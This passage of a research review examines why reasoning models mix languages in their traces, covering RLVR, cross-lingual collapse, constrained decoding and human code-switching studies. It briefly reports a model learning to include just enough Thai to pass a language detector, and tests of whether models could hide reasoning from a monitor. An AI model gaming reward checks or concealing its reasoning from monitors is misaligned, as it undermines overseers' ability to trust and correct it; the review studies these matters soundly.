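The DeepSeek rows fit less well. R1-Zero is V3-Base trained only with RLVR, so this is the only pair in the table that isolates the effect of RLVR, and R1-Zero switched languages on a smaller share of problems than V3-Base. Li and colleagues set the V3-Base figure aside because that model tends to ramble endlessly about irrelevant things, so the pair is weak evidence either way. R1-Zero also switched on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek-AI built to mix languages less. Greedy decoding may explain this, since DeepSeek-AI instead sampled at a temperature of 1 during R1-Zero's training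 and 0.6 in its tests.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of these comparisons are controlled, and they call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary. QwQ and R1 went through other training besides RLVR, on data that nobody outside the companies has seen.

### Watching one model change

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show the effect of training more clearly. Li and colleagues examined seven from the Tina-Open-RS1 run, which applied GRPO to the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. This time the problems were in English.

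| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Score, mixed | Score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Mixing rose from a quarter of responses to all of them during training. Up to step 800, mixed responses also scored higher, and GRPO reinforces higher-scoring responses. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, yet mixing kept spreading until every response was mixed. The step 1,200 result contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that mixed responses consistently did better.

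That exception is too unreliable to favour drift over strategy. The figures are consistent with a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint, which would mean the single-language score at step 1,200 comes from about nine responses. In the earlier rows, the mixed responses may have scored higher partly because they came from easier problems. Li and colleagues report each score relative to a group average, and at every checkpoint that average is the same for both kinds of response. The two averages would normally differ if they had compared responses to the same problem.

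The model also mixed languages on a quarter of English problems before this training began, which is odd because the two larger distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never switched languages on them. The small model may be less stable, in which case its path to 100% is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Collapse into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides the controlled comparison that Li and colleagues lacked. The team translated GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, into five languages and trained small models on each version with GRPO. They measured accuracy and the share of words in the target language before and after training. Here are the results for six of the fifteen combinations.

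| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

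The team calls the large drops "Cross-lingual Collapse". In the Ukrainian run with Llama, the change happened quickly, between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy jumped. OLMo-2, which its developers trained mainly on English, collapsed in all five languages. A larger 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model also collapsed in Chinese and Korean, while Llama-3.1 8B kept more than 90% of its words in the target language in both cases.

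The paper describes collapse as a return to the dominant language of pretraining, most severe in languages with little training text. The first claim is plausible, but every large shift reported in the paper is into English, so the experiment can't show whether the model returns to the dominant language or to the language in which it is best at maths. The second claim fits the results less well, because Llama collapsed in Ukrainian and mostly kept reasoning in Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. The gap between a model's ability in English and in the target language probably matters more than how much text exists in that language.

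Harder problems make collapse more likely. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen's traces were 94.0% Korean. With more difficult problems added to the training set, they were 14.5% Korean, and 2.1% on MATH500. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The shift also appeared on general-knowledge questions in Korean, where the share of Korean words was 71.6% after the easier training and 23.4% after the harder training.

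For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same model on Korean solutions to the same two sets of problems. The fine-tuned model kept 96.8% of its words in Korean on GSM8K but reached only 30.9% accuracy on MATH500. Both methods used the same starting model and problems, but only reinforcement learning led to English. This is the best evidence in the literature that RLVR itself can change the language of a trace.

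GRPO can reinforce an English trace only if the model writes one during training, so sampling settings also affect language mixing. In the Ukrainian run, lowering top-p from 1.0 to 0.8 kept 81.9% of words in Ukrainian, and lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 kept 81.2%. Both changes make unlikely tokens rarer, including the English word that might have started the first successful English trace. Sampling noise during training can therefore affect which language the model reasons in, even if people later run it with greedy decoding.

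Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from the model applying to Chinese questions a skill it already had in English. The team tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on the same problems in English and Chinese. Before training, it solved 46.4% of them in both languages and 35.8% only in English. Afterwards, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English. A collapsed trace is almost entirely English, unlike the alternation between languages that Li and colleagues found in QwQ. Its benefit could therefore come from reasoning in English throughout rather than from switching.

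### What it costs to prevent

The same study tried several ways of keeping Llama's traces in Ukrainian. The proportion reward adds 0.5 times the share of Ukrainian words to the reward for a correct answer, and the threshold reward adds a fixed 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian. Filtering throws out any training response that is at least half English and samples another.

| Method | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
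|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Correct answer only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Proportion reward | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Filtering | 63.8% | 88.0% |

With all three methods, accuracy was seven to nine points lower than when the language was left unconstrained, but still eight to ten points higher than before training, so roughly half of the improvement didn't depend on English. Training on four languages at once gave similar results, with 63.5% accuracy and 79.6% Ukrainian. Training on Ukrainian and Korean together did not prevent the collapse.

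The accuracy lost by enforcing language consistency varies between studies. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, *LANG* (2026) reports that a prompting method raised language consistency on one benchmark from 23.3% to 85.1%, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. Its own training method combines hints in each language with a language reward, and it reports near-perfect consistency without that drop. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a language term to the reward restored it without reducing accuracy. If some models can be both consistent and accurate, the loss in other cases may reflect weak skills in the target language or a poorly designed reward, rather than the removal of any benefit from mixing itself.

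Newer rewards are often stricter than DeepSeek's. In *R3S* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 only if a detector finds both the trace and the answer in the target language and the response passes checks for format and repetition. A wrong answer that passes all these checks earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. If the detector caught every mixed trace, this reward would change the average advantage of mixing in the eight Chinese answers above from +0.26 to −0.65. *ReasonXL* (2026) scores the trace and the rest of the response separately, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives language a modest weight in the total reward.

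The effect of a language reward depends on which part of the response the detector checks. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) points out that CURE-Med, a medical reasoning method covering 13 languages, enforces the language of the final answer but not of the trace. A model trained this way could reason in English and answer in Swahili without losing reward.

A strict language rule can even produce mixing if its detector is weak. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, a method that rewards a model for passing a language check on its response and for reasoning that a judge model finds to match its own English reasoning. The resulting traces often contained Chinese and English words, and one that was supposed to be in Thai mixed Thai fragments with Chinese characters and broken formulas. The paper's explanation is that the model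 learned to include just enough Thai to pass the detector, while relying on English and Chinese patterns to earn the judge model's reward. A reader who didn't know about these conflicting rewards might easily mistake such a trace for evidence of multilingual thought.

### Models that learn from other models' traces

Developers produce many reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning a model on traces written by a stronger one, without applying RLVR to them. Wang and colleagues compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with the models they started from, using the knights-and-knaves puzzles in six languages. The figures are the entropy of the languages in the output, so 0 means a single language.

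| Starting model | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

French had the highest entropy in two of the three distilled models, and English stayed close to zero in all of them. Entropy did not change the same way for every language, and on Chinese puzzles it fell from 0.26 to 0.09 in the 32B model.

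DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned these models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, after discarding the reasoning traces with mixed languages. The distilled models still came to mix languages more, probably because the examples were mostly in Chinese and English. A model that has seen long reasoning in only those two languages sometimes switches to English when reasoning about a French question. The s1 models, which learned to reason in English from just 1,000 traces, are a more extreme case.

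Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't trace the causes in training. Their comparison also has a weakness, because the distilled models reason at greater length, and a longer trace has more room for a switch. Still, it shows that a model can mix languages heavily with no reinforcement learning of its own. More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily undo the mixing, either. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that a distilled Qwen model's share of Korean words fell steeply after further reinforcement learning on Korean problems.

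### Training history and present computation

Llama's two Ukrainian runs started from the same weights and used the same problems. At the outset, they differed only in whether the reward included the proportion term. One ended up writing 0.3% of its words in Ukrainian and the other 81.6%. The traces alone can't establish that one model thinks in English and the other in Ukrainian, or that training changed their middle layers in different ways, though it may have.

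The same caution applies to a single switch. When QwQ writes "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, the immediate cause is the probability of that token at that position. Training set this probability over a huge number of earlier problems, where the word may have helped or may only have appeared in traces that succeeded for other reasons. The switch is therefore evidence that training encouraged or tolerated the habit, but not that the present problem called for it.

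In the collapse experiments, every large shift in the language of traces was towards English, and the largest gains in accuracy came with such shifts. Chance can't explain this pattern, because random drift should move models away from English about as often as towards it. English must have earned more reward, which supports the view that reasoning in a model's strongest language is a useful strategy. This doesn't show that inserting an English word into a Chinese trace is also useful.

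## Whether switching languages helps the model reason

A model's answers may improve when its reasoning trace changes language. The model may simply reason better in the new language, or the switching itself may help, for example by letting the model use whichever language suits each step. The evidence for the first explanation is strong, especially when the other language has little training text. The evidence for the second comes mostly from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and lacks an important control.

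To show that mixing languages has a benefit of its own, researchers have to show that mixed traces beat the better single language. Most experiments compare them only with the language of the prompt. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems when it reasons only in Hindi and 70% when it reasons only in English. Mixed traces that score 65% beat Hindi, but the model would have done better by staying in English.

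### Blocking English in Chinese traces

In the best-known experiment, Li and colleagues blocked English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese prompts but left mathematical notation alone. They did this with constrained decoding, which sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero while the model writes.

On MATH500, the constraint lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the constraint had no effect on average. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies that roughly 54 problems went from right to wrong and roughly 26 from wrong to right.

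The same constraint raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank maths problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model is better at these problems in Chinese, probably because it saw many like them in Chinese during pretraining, but switches into English anyway.

| Problem set | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Chinese prompts, English blocked |
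|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.6% | 90.6% | about 85% |
| Gaokao Cloze | 84.3% | 87.7% | above 87.7% |

This explanation concerns which language is better rather than switching. English words helped on the problems where the model did better in English and hurt on those where it did better in Chinese. The mixed traces in the middle column did not score highest on either set. The two-point gap on MATH500 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that mixing is worse than reasoning in English, but the table has no evidence that mixing is better.

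### What else the constraint changes

Blocking a language also forces the model to write text that it considers unlikely. If the tokens that remain had a total probability of m, each becomes 1/m times as probable. A standard measure of how far this moves the model from its usual predictions is:

shift = log₂(1/m) bits

If "undefined" has a probability of 40% and two good Chinese words share the other 60%, blocking English shifts the distribution by 0.74 bits, and the model can still choose either Chinese word. If the model was about to write "Wait" with a probability of 95%, the shift is 4.3 bits, and the model may have to continue from a Chinese token that fits poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this hard constraint may lower accuracy by itself.

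Small changes to a long trace can also change its final answer. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues blocked or forced a switch at a single position and compared the final answer with the one the model gave otherwise. On held-out problems, about 21% of these edits on MATH500 and 29% on Gaokao changed whether the answer was right, with nearly as many answers going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Problems with many switches contribute more edits and tend to be harder, so the answer to a typical problem is probably less sensitive to these edits than the percentages suggest. Still, if a trace goes wrong after losing one English word, that is little reason to think the word helped the model reason.

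Fragility alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The split of 54 losses and 26 gains is too uneven for that, so blocking English did harm the model on MATH500. It is unclear whether the harm came from losing English or from having to write unlikely words.

The missing control is a substitution of equal probability within the same language:

1. Find a place where the model is about to switch into English, and record the probability of the Chinese token that it has to write instead, say 5%.
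2. Find a similar place where the model is about to continue in Chinese, and make it write a different Chinese token that also has a probability of 5%.
3. Make as many of these substitutions as the language constraint made, and let the model finish.

The drop in accuracy due to losing English is then the accuracy with Chinese substitutions minus the accuracy with English blocked. If the substitutions alone lowered MATH500 accuracy to 86%, losing English would account for only about one of the 5.6 points, and if they left it at 90.6%, losing English would account for all of them. Li and colleagues didn't run this control. Their Gaokao result shows that the constraint isn't always harmful overall, but a gain from staying in Chinese could have outweighed the damage there.

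### A probe for useful switches

Li and colleagues argue that QwQ's language mixing is useful but would be more so if it were timed better. To test this, they used the single-position edits to label each switch as beneficial if the answer was right only with it, harmful if the answer was right only without it, and neutral if it made no difference.

They then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's hidden states at five layers and predicts the label. The probe also receives the direction of the switch, whether the model made it naturally, and how evenly the next token's probability is divided between English and Chinese. As the model generates text, the system blocks natural switches that the probe predicts are harmful. It also forces switches that the probe predicts are beneficial, but only where both languages are likely.

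With the probe, accuracy rose by 1.62 ± 1.01 points on MATH500 and 2.92 ± 2.12 points on Gaokao Cloze. These are means and standard deviations over five random train-test splits. Each test set had only about 100 MATH500 problems or 24 Gaokao problems, so the average gains amount to about 1.6 more problems solved on MATH500 and 0.7 on Gaokao Cloze. The five splits also share many of the same problems, so their results are not fully independent.

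More strangely, the gains have little to do with how well the probe predicts. Li and colleagues scored the probe's predictions with a utility measure that adds 1 for each harmful switch blocked or beneficial switch forced, subtracts 1 for each of the opposite mistakes, and averages over all positions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Utility | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 0.0056 | +1.62 |
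| Gaokao Cloze | Gaokao Cloze | 0.00014 | +2.92 |
| MATH500 | Gaokao Cloze | −0.0004 | +2.12 |
| Gaokao Cloze | MATH500 | 0.0024 | +3.00 |
| MATH500 | AIME 2024 | 0.0036 | 0.00 |
| Gaokao Cloze | AIME 2024 | 0.0054 | +3.33 |

A Chinese prompt leads to about eight potential switches, so multiplying the utility by eight gives a rough forecast of the gain. The forecast is 4.5 points for MATH500 and 0.1 for Gaokao, yet Gaokao had the larger gain. In the third row, the probe made slightly more bad decisions than good ones, but accuracy still rose. The 3.33-point gain on AIME is one problem out of 30. Either the test sets are too small to show much, or the gains don't come from picking the right switches.

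They could come from recognising traces that are going wrong. By definition, a natural switch is harmful only if blocking it corrects a wrong answer, and a forced switch is beneficial only if it corrects one. So both of the labels that trigger an intervention occur only in failing traces. Disturbing a failing trace can't make its answer worse and, because traces are fragile, will sometimes make it right. If hidden states contain signs that an answer is going to be wrong, the probe could raise accuracy by disturbing those traces, even if the language of the new word made no difference. The same control would test this, with a Chinese substitution wherever the probe would trigger a change of language.

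The paper's examples don't settle the matter either. In one, the probe replaces the Chinese name of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the English one, which changes only the language. In another, it replaces 表达式 with "notation", which Li and colleagues point out matches the phrase "in standard notation" a line earlier. But 表达式 means "expression", so the edit also changed the meaning, and the Chinese word for notation might have worked just as well.

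### One script or two

Wang and colleagues constrained the script of the trace rather than its language, because tokens from different scripts don't overlap. They blocked every token outside the permitted scripts until the trace ended, then let the model write its answer freely. These are average accuracies on knights-and-knaves puzzles for three distilled R1 models.

| Prompt | No constraint | Prompt's own script | Latin | Han | Latin and Han |
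|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

Restricting the trace to Latin script improved accuracy on Hindi prompts by a relative 44% to 115%, depending on the model. The largest gain was from 33% to 71%. On English, French and Chinese prompts, the models did about as well in the prompt's own script as with no constraint, and much worse in the other script. So the best language for the trace depends on the prompt.

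The last column is relevant to switching. If moving between two strong languages helped, models that could use both Latin and Han script should have beaten models limited to one. On average they were never more than a point ahead of the better single script, and on Japanese prompts they were eight points behind. The test is imperfect because a model allowed to use two scripts may still use only one, and a "single-script" trace could mix languages that share the Latin script, such as English and Spanish. It is still the closest published comparison to the one needed to test the second claim, and it does not support that claim.

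The one exception is the 32-billion-parameter model on Arabic prompts, which scored 81% when it could use Arabic and Han, against 49% for Latin, its best single script. With Arabic and Han, the other two models scored 31% and 38%, below their own best single scripts. One result out of three is weak evidence, but a 32-point gain is large enough that somebody should try to repeat it.

For Hindi, Wang and colleagues also tested a constraint that allowed Devanagari, Latin and Han together. This constraint permits Hindi, English and Chinese, so it should hardly have affected these traces. Yet it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 66%. Most of that model's 115% gain therefore appeared without any pressure to use Latin script, and the paper doesn't explain why. Compared with this looser constraint, allowing only Latin script raised the score by 5 points for the 70-billion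 model and 28 for the 32-billion model, and lowered it by 1 for the 14-billion model. Latin script still looks better than Devanagari for these models, but by less than the 115% figure suggests.

### Changing the language without blocking tokens

A gentler method, which Liu and colleagues also used, is to start the trace with a phrase in the chosen language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with telling the model which language to think in. Models often ignored the instruction and reasoned in English. Starting the trace for them was much more effective. The table gives two distilled R1 models' accuracy on multilingual exam questions and, in brackets, the share of the trace's text that was in the prompt's language.

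| Model | Prompt | Told to use the language | Trace started in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Bengali | 56% (2%) | 34% (94%) |
| Qwen-14B | Hindi | 47% (4%) | 36% (77%) |
| Qwen-14B | French | 62% (17%) | 68% (97%) |
| Llama-70B | Bengali | 51% (1%) | 62% (91%) |
| Llama-70B | Hindi | 65% (4%) | 75% (73%) |
| Llama-70B | Yoruba | 40% (9%) | 36% (94%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that making a model reason in the prompt's language often lowers accuracy. The smaller model's results in Bengali and Hindi fit that conclusion, but the larger model became more accurate in 8 of the 14 languages other than English and less accurate in only 4. Its Hindi result is especially surprising because the same model scored 3% on Wang and colleagues' puzzles when it could write only Devanagari. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since multiple-choice exam questions are easier to get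 right than logic puzzles, but they still suggest that blocking tokens makes a model look worse at reasoning in a language than it is.

Training a model to use one language avoids forcing it to write unlikely text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared models rewarded for reasoning in English with models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language. The first group wrote 90.7% of its responses in English, and the second wrote 94.9% in the training language. The models rewarded for English were more accurate on average. The gap was smaller than in earlier work, but English still had a large advantage for some combinations of model and language.

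Other studies found similar results. Qwen3-4B's average score fell by 2.17 points when *MET* (2026) made it reason about moral questions in the language of the prompt, without extra training. On benchmarks in Southeast Asian languages, *DeepSEA* (2026) found that reasoning in English was as good as or better than reasoning in the local language, particularly for languages with little training text. The English condition also used English instructions, so the reasoning language wasn't the only difference. Frontier models gained less from English, which suggests that its advantage comes from gaps in a model's training and may shrink as those gaps close.

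Some of these comparisons may understate the advantage of English. *ExpLang* (2026) points out that when researchers ask for a non-English trace but the model partly uses English, the score for the other language is too high. It therefore recommends excluding such traces or counting them as wrong.

### What a trace in the wrong language gets wrong

Zhao and colleagues also swapped traces between languages, and the trace affected accuracy far more than the language of the question did. They gave the 14-billion-parameter model a question in one language and a finished trace from another, and asked for the answer immediately. On grade-school maths problems, the model got 87% right in Chinese with its own Chinese traces and 38% right in Telugu with its own Telugu traces. Its accuracy on the Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese traces, and its accuracy on the Chinese questions fell to 40%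 with Telugu traces.

Translating poor traces into English hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues say that Swahili and Telugu traces usually worked better after translation, but their figures support this only for Swahili. Averaged over the 11 question languages, accuracy rose from 31% to 32% when Swahili traces were translated and fell from 39% to 35% when Telugu traces were. The model seems to make mistakes while reasoning in Telugu that remain after translation. If it only had trouble reading Telugu, translation should have helped a great deal.

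This suggests that switching languages could help only if it happens before the mistake, by leading the model to write a better next step. Translating existing steps into English would achieve little. Li and colleagues found that when QwQ got stuck and switched fully to English, it often still failed, as one would expect if it had already made the error.

The swaps don't fully test the chain of reasoning, though, because a model can often copy the answer from the end of the trace. Zhao and colleagues changed one number in the last sentence of each trace. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 64 points on Chinese questions but only 16 on English ones. The model gave the altered number as its answer 59% of the time in Chinese and 12% in English. A Telugu trace may therefore fail mainly because it ends with the wrong number, wherever the mistake began.

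### Several languages across several attempts

Languages can complement one another even when a model doesn't switch between them within a trace. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) had models attempt the same questions in several languages and counted a question as solved if at least one attempt was right. On difficult science questions, no single language was best at every level of difficulty. The paper suggests this is one reason using several languages raises the maximum possible score.

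The arithmetic is simple. If a model is right 60% of the time in each of two languages, and its mistakes in them are unrelated, then:

P(at least one right) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

Two unrelated attempts in English would also give 84%. So a second language helps only if an attempt in it shares fewer mistakes with the first English attempt than another English attempt would. Even then, 84% is a ceiling, because something still has to pick the right answer from the two.

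Training can use this variety because a program checks the answers. *ExpLang* trained models to choose a thinking language during reinforcement learning, and they improved more than models trained only in English, with fewer thinking tokens. This is good evidence that access to several languages can help a model learn. But the models chose a language for a whole trace, so the result doesn't show whether switching mid-sentence helps, as when a Chinese sentence ends in "undefined".

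### Evidence that mixing hurts

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, concluded that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability, the opposite of Li and colleagues' conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves puzzles, which raised its average accuracy from 19% to 89%. They then compared the scores of responses that contained particular words with those of responses that didn't. Responses containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower.

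This is only a correlation, and harder puzzles could explain it. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones, whatever language it uses. If Chinese words appear in 2% of the easy traces and 20% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the results are:

- with Chinese words: (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) / 0.22 ≈ 63% correct
- without: (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) / 1.78 ≈ 79% correct

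Mixing appears to cost 16 points, although in this example it has no effect at all.

The same analysis found that responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower. The hyphen almost certainly doesn't affect the model's reasoning, so a correlation between a word and scores doesn't show that the word itself helps or hurts. "Recheck" also went with lower scores, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the model writes it when it is unsure of its answer. Chinese words could likewise be a sign of difficulty.

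Chinese words also became more frequent over the first 1,800 training steps, while the model was improving. If they were harmful, training should have made them rarer, although responses also became about four times as long, which gave any word more chances to appear. Xie and colleagues speculate that some Chinese tokens might produce hidden states that help the model. Li and colleagues' checkpoints of a small R1 model mostly showed the opposite correlation, which differences in difficulty could also explain. Lin and Jurgens add that performance can be predicted from a mixed trace's main language, how accurately it is worded and how often it switches, so different kinds of mixing may have different effects.

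### Strategy or habit

Li and colleagues call language mixing a "deliberate strategy". The phrase could mean that the model selects a language because it suits the problem or, much more weakly, that training reinforced a habit because it often led to right answers.

Research on whether models can control their traces casts some doubt on the stronger meaning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Traces often included a statement that the model was breaking the instruction, and the violations continued after it.

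Larger models had somewhat better control, but control got worse with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one OLMo-3 model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Reinforcement learning is also the stage that most often increases language mixing, so a model may mix languages more as it becomes less able to control how it writes.

Zhao and colleagues tested instructions about language, which OpenAI didn't do. When they told the 70-billion-parameter R1 model to think in Bengali, only 1% of its trace was in Bengali, compared with 91% when they wrote the first words of the trace for it. The model could reason in Bengali, but the instruction had almost no effect on the trace.

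None of this rules out the stronger meaning. Following an arbitrary instruction about style is different from choosing useful words unprompted. A model can pick the right substitution in an algebra problem without being able to write the solution in lowercase on request. OpenAI also describes its tests as a proxy, designed to find out whether models could hide their reasoning from a monitor. Models with so little control probably don't plan their language switches as a matter of style, but a switch could still depend on what would help solve the problem.

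A model with such sensitivity should match its language to the problem. On the Gaokao problems, however, QwQ kept switching to English even though Chinese worked better. That looks like a habit carried over from problems where English had helped. The models in *x1* come closer to a strategy. They reasoned in the prompt's language more often in the languages and cultures where the original models had done worst, with Russian and Chinese maths problems as the main exception. They were trained specifically to choose a thinking language, while QwQ, as far as anyone outside Alibaba knows, was not.

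## What human code-switching predicts about models

Decades of research on human code-switching suggest that if models switch languages for the reasons people do, they should switch at words that are hard to find in the current language, near words that both languages share, and at points where both grammars allow it. Each switch should also make processing slightly harder. The main studies of reasoning traces have tested little of this directly. The largest survey, by Lin and Jurgens, mostly measures how much models mix languages rather than where in a sentence they do it. People also often switch for the sake of a listener, and that kind of switching has no counterpart in a trace.

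### The cost of a switch

Experiments reviewed in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* (Gade, Declerck and colleagues, 2021) indicate that when bilinguals speak one language, the other stays active, and they sometimes use a word from it by mistake, even when the situation calls for only one language. Psychologists therefore want to know how speakers keep to the language they intend.

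The standard way to study language switching is to make people switch and time them. Meuter and Allport (1999), in *Bilingual language switching in naming*, had bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language, in an unpredictable order. People were slower when the language had changed since the previous numeral. They were also slower switching into their first language than into their second, which seems backwards. The usual explanation is that speaking the weaker language requires suppressing the stronger one, and the suppression takes a moment to wear off. The delays are short. *The Interplay Between Language Form and Concept During Language Switching* measured 87 milliseconds for a switch into Chinese and 72 for a switch into English in one picture-naming experiment.

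The slowdown from switching languages is much better established than the finding that it is larger when people switch into their stronger language. Bobb and Wodniecka (2013), in *Language switching in picture naming*, point out that later experiments didn't always find this difference. Gade and colleagues pooled 73 studies and found little evidence that the difference is a general effect, even after allowing for how well people knew each language and how long they had to prepare.

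Switching languages doesn't delay a language model's next token, because the model does the same amount of computation for each token. Any difficulty with switching would have to appear in other ways, such as less certain predictions, more mistakes or a longer trace. One test would compare the entropy of the model's predictions over the 20 tokens after a switch with the entropy at matched positions where the language stayed the same.

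The suppression account predicts that switching into English, usually the model's stronger language, will be harder than switching out of it. But a model has had more practice predicting English, which is a good reason to expect the opposite. It would therefore be striking to find that switches into English are harder. Failing to find this would show little, because the effect is unreliable even in people.

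### Switching to the easier word

Switching slows bilinguals less when they can choose the language. In a 2009 study, Gollan and Ferreira let Spanish–English bilinguals name pictures in whichever language they liked. *What about proactive language control?* reports that second-language learners became slower in their first language when they could mix languages, but faster in their second. Gollan and Ferreira attributed this to the learners using their second language for simple words and keeping the first for harder ones.

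Later work supports this. Spanish–Basque bilinguals tended to name a picture in Spanish if its Basque name was slow to come to mind, and in Basque if the Spanish name was slow. *Task Irrelevant External Cues Can Influence Language Selection in Voluntary Object Naming* describes an experiment by Kleinman and Gollan in which people repeatedly named a small set of pictures, each in whichever language was easiest, and switching didn't slow them down. But *Dual-tasking while using two languages* reports that in many studies people still slow down when they switch by choice, and in some they slow down as much as when they switch on command.

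For ordinary text, researchers usually estimate how hard a word is to reach from how predictable it is. The measure is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 1 bit at a probability of one half to 3 bits at one eighth. In 2020, Calvillo and colleagues applied this measure to online posts by Chinese students at American universities, who sometimes put an English word into a Chinese sentence. They had these sentences translated fully into Chinese and compared them with similar sentences originally written entirely in Chinese. The Chinese translations of the English words had higher surprisal than comparable words in the other sentences.

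Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2026), in *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*, repeated the analysis on 1,476 of these sentences and found the same effect, but the difference was only about 1 bit. They also found that, relative to the average for each language, the English word was less predictable than the Chinese word it replaced. It should have been more predictable if people switch to save themselves effort. The same was true in 6,171 utterances of Chinese–English speech. They conclude that ease for the speaker can't be the whole explanation, and speculate that a switch warns the listener that something unexpected is coming.

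That conclusion depends on a questionable baseline. Most of the switched words were nouns, while the English average includes easily predicted words like "the" and "of". An English noun may therefore look unusually surprising against that average even in an ordinary English sentence. Chinese has no articles to lower its average in the same way. The language models that supplied the probabilities for the written posts were also trained on Wikipedia, which poorly reflects the words a student uses every day.

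For a model, the ease account can be true by definition. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the first token of any switch is at least as probable as every token in the original language. Finding that QwQ-32B-Preview switches to English where its probabilities favour English would therefore only describe how greedy decoding works.

A real test needs a separate measure of difficulty, as in Calvillo and colleagues' study. Researchers could check whether the Chinese words that English replaced are rarer in Chinese text than other words of the same type in the trace. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and Jurgens report such a comparison. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of Li and colleagues' examples, since "Wait a minute" replaces a phrase that is easy to write in Chinese.

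The human data also cast some doubt on Li and colleagues' suggestion that precision is a reason for switching on words such as "undefined". Bhattacharya and van Schijndel asked three native Mandarin speakers to compare the English and Chinese words in 148 of the sentences. They judged the Chinese word at least as precise in more than two thirds of cases. This is only rough evidence, because the three often disagreed. Everyday posts also differ from mathematics, where a term can have an exact technical meaning in one language and a vaguer equivalent in another.

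### Words that both languages share

The linguist Michael Clyne studied German and Dutch speakers in Australia and noticed that they often switched languages next to words that exist in both, such as names and cognates (words with a similar form and meaning in two languages, like "hotel" in English and Spanish). Clyne proposed that a shared word triggers a switch by activating the other language.

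In 2006, Broersma and de Bot tested this on recorded conversations in Dutch and Moroccan Arabic. They argued that Clyne's version, in which a trigger affects only the words beside it, doesn't fit what is known about speaking, because speakers choose a word's language before they settle word order. In their version, a trigger makes switching more likely throughout the same clause. The conversations supported part of Clyne's version but fitted theirs better.

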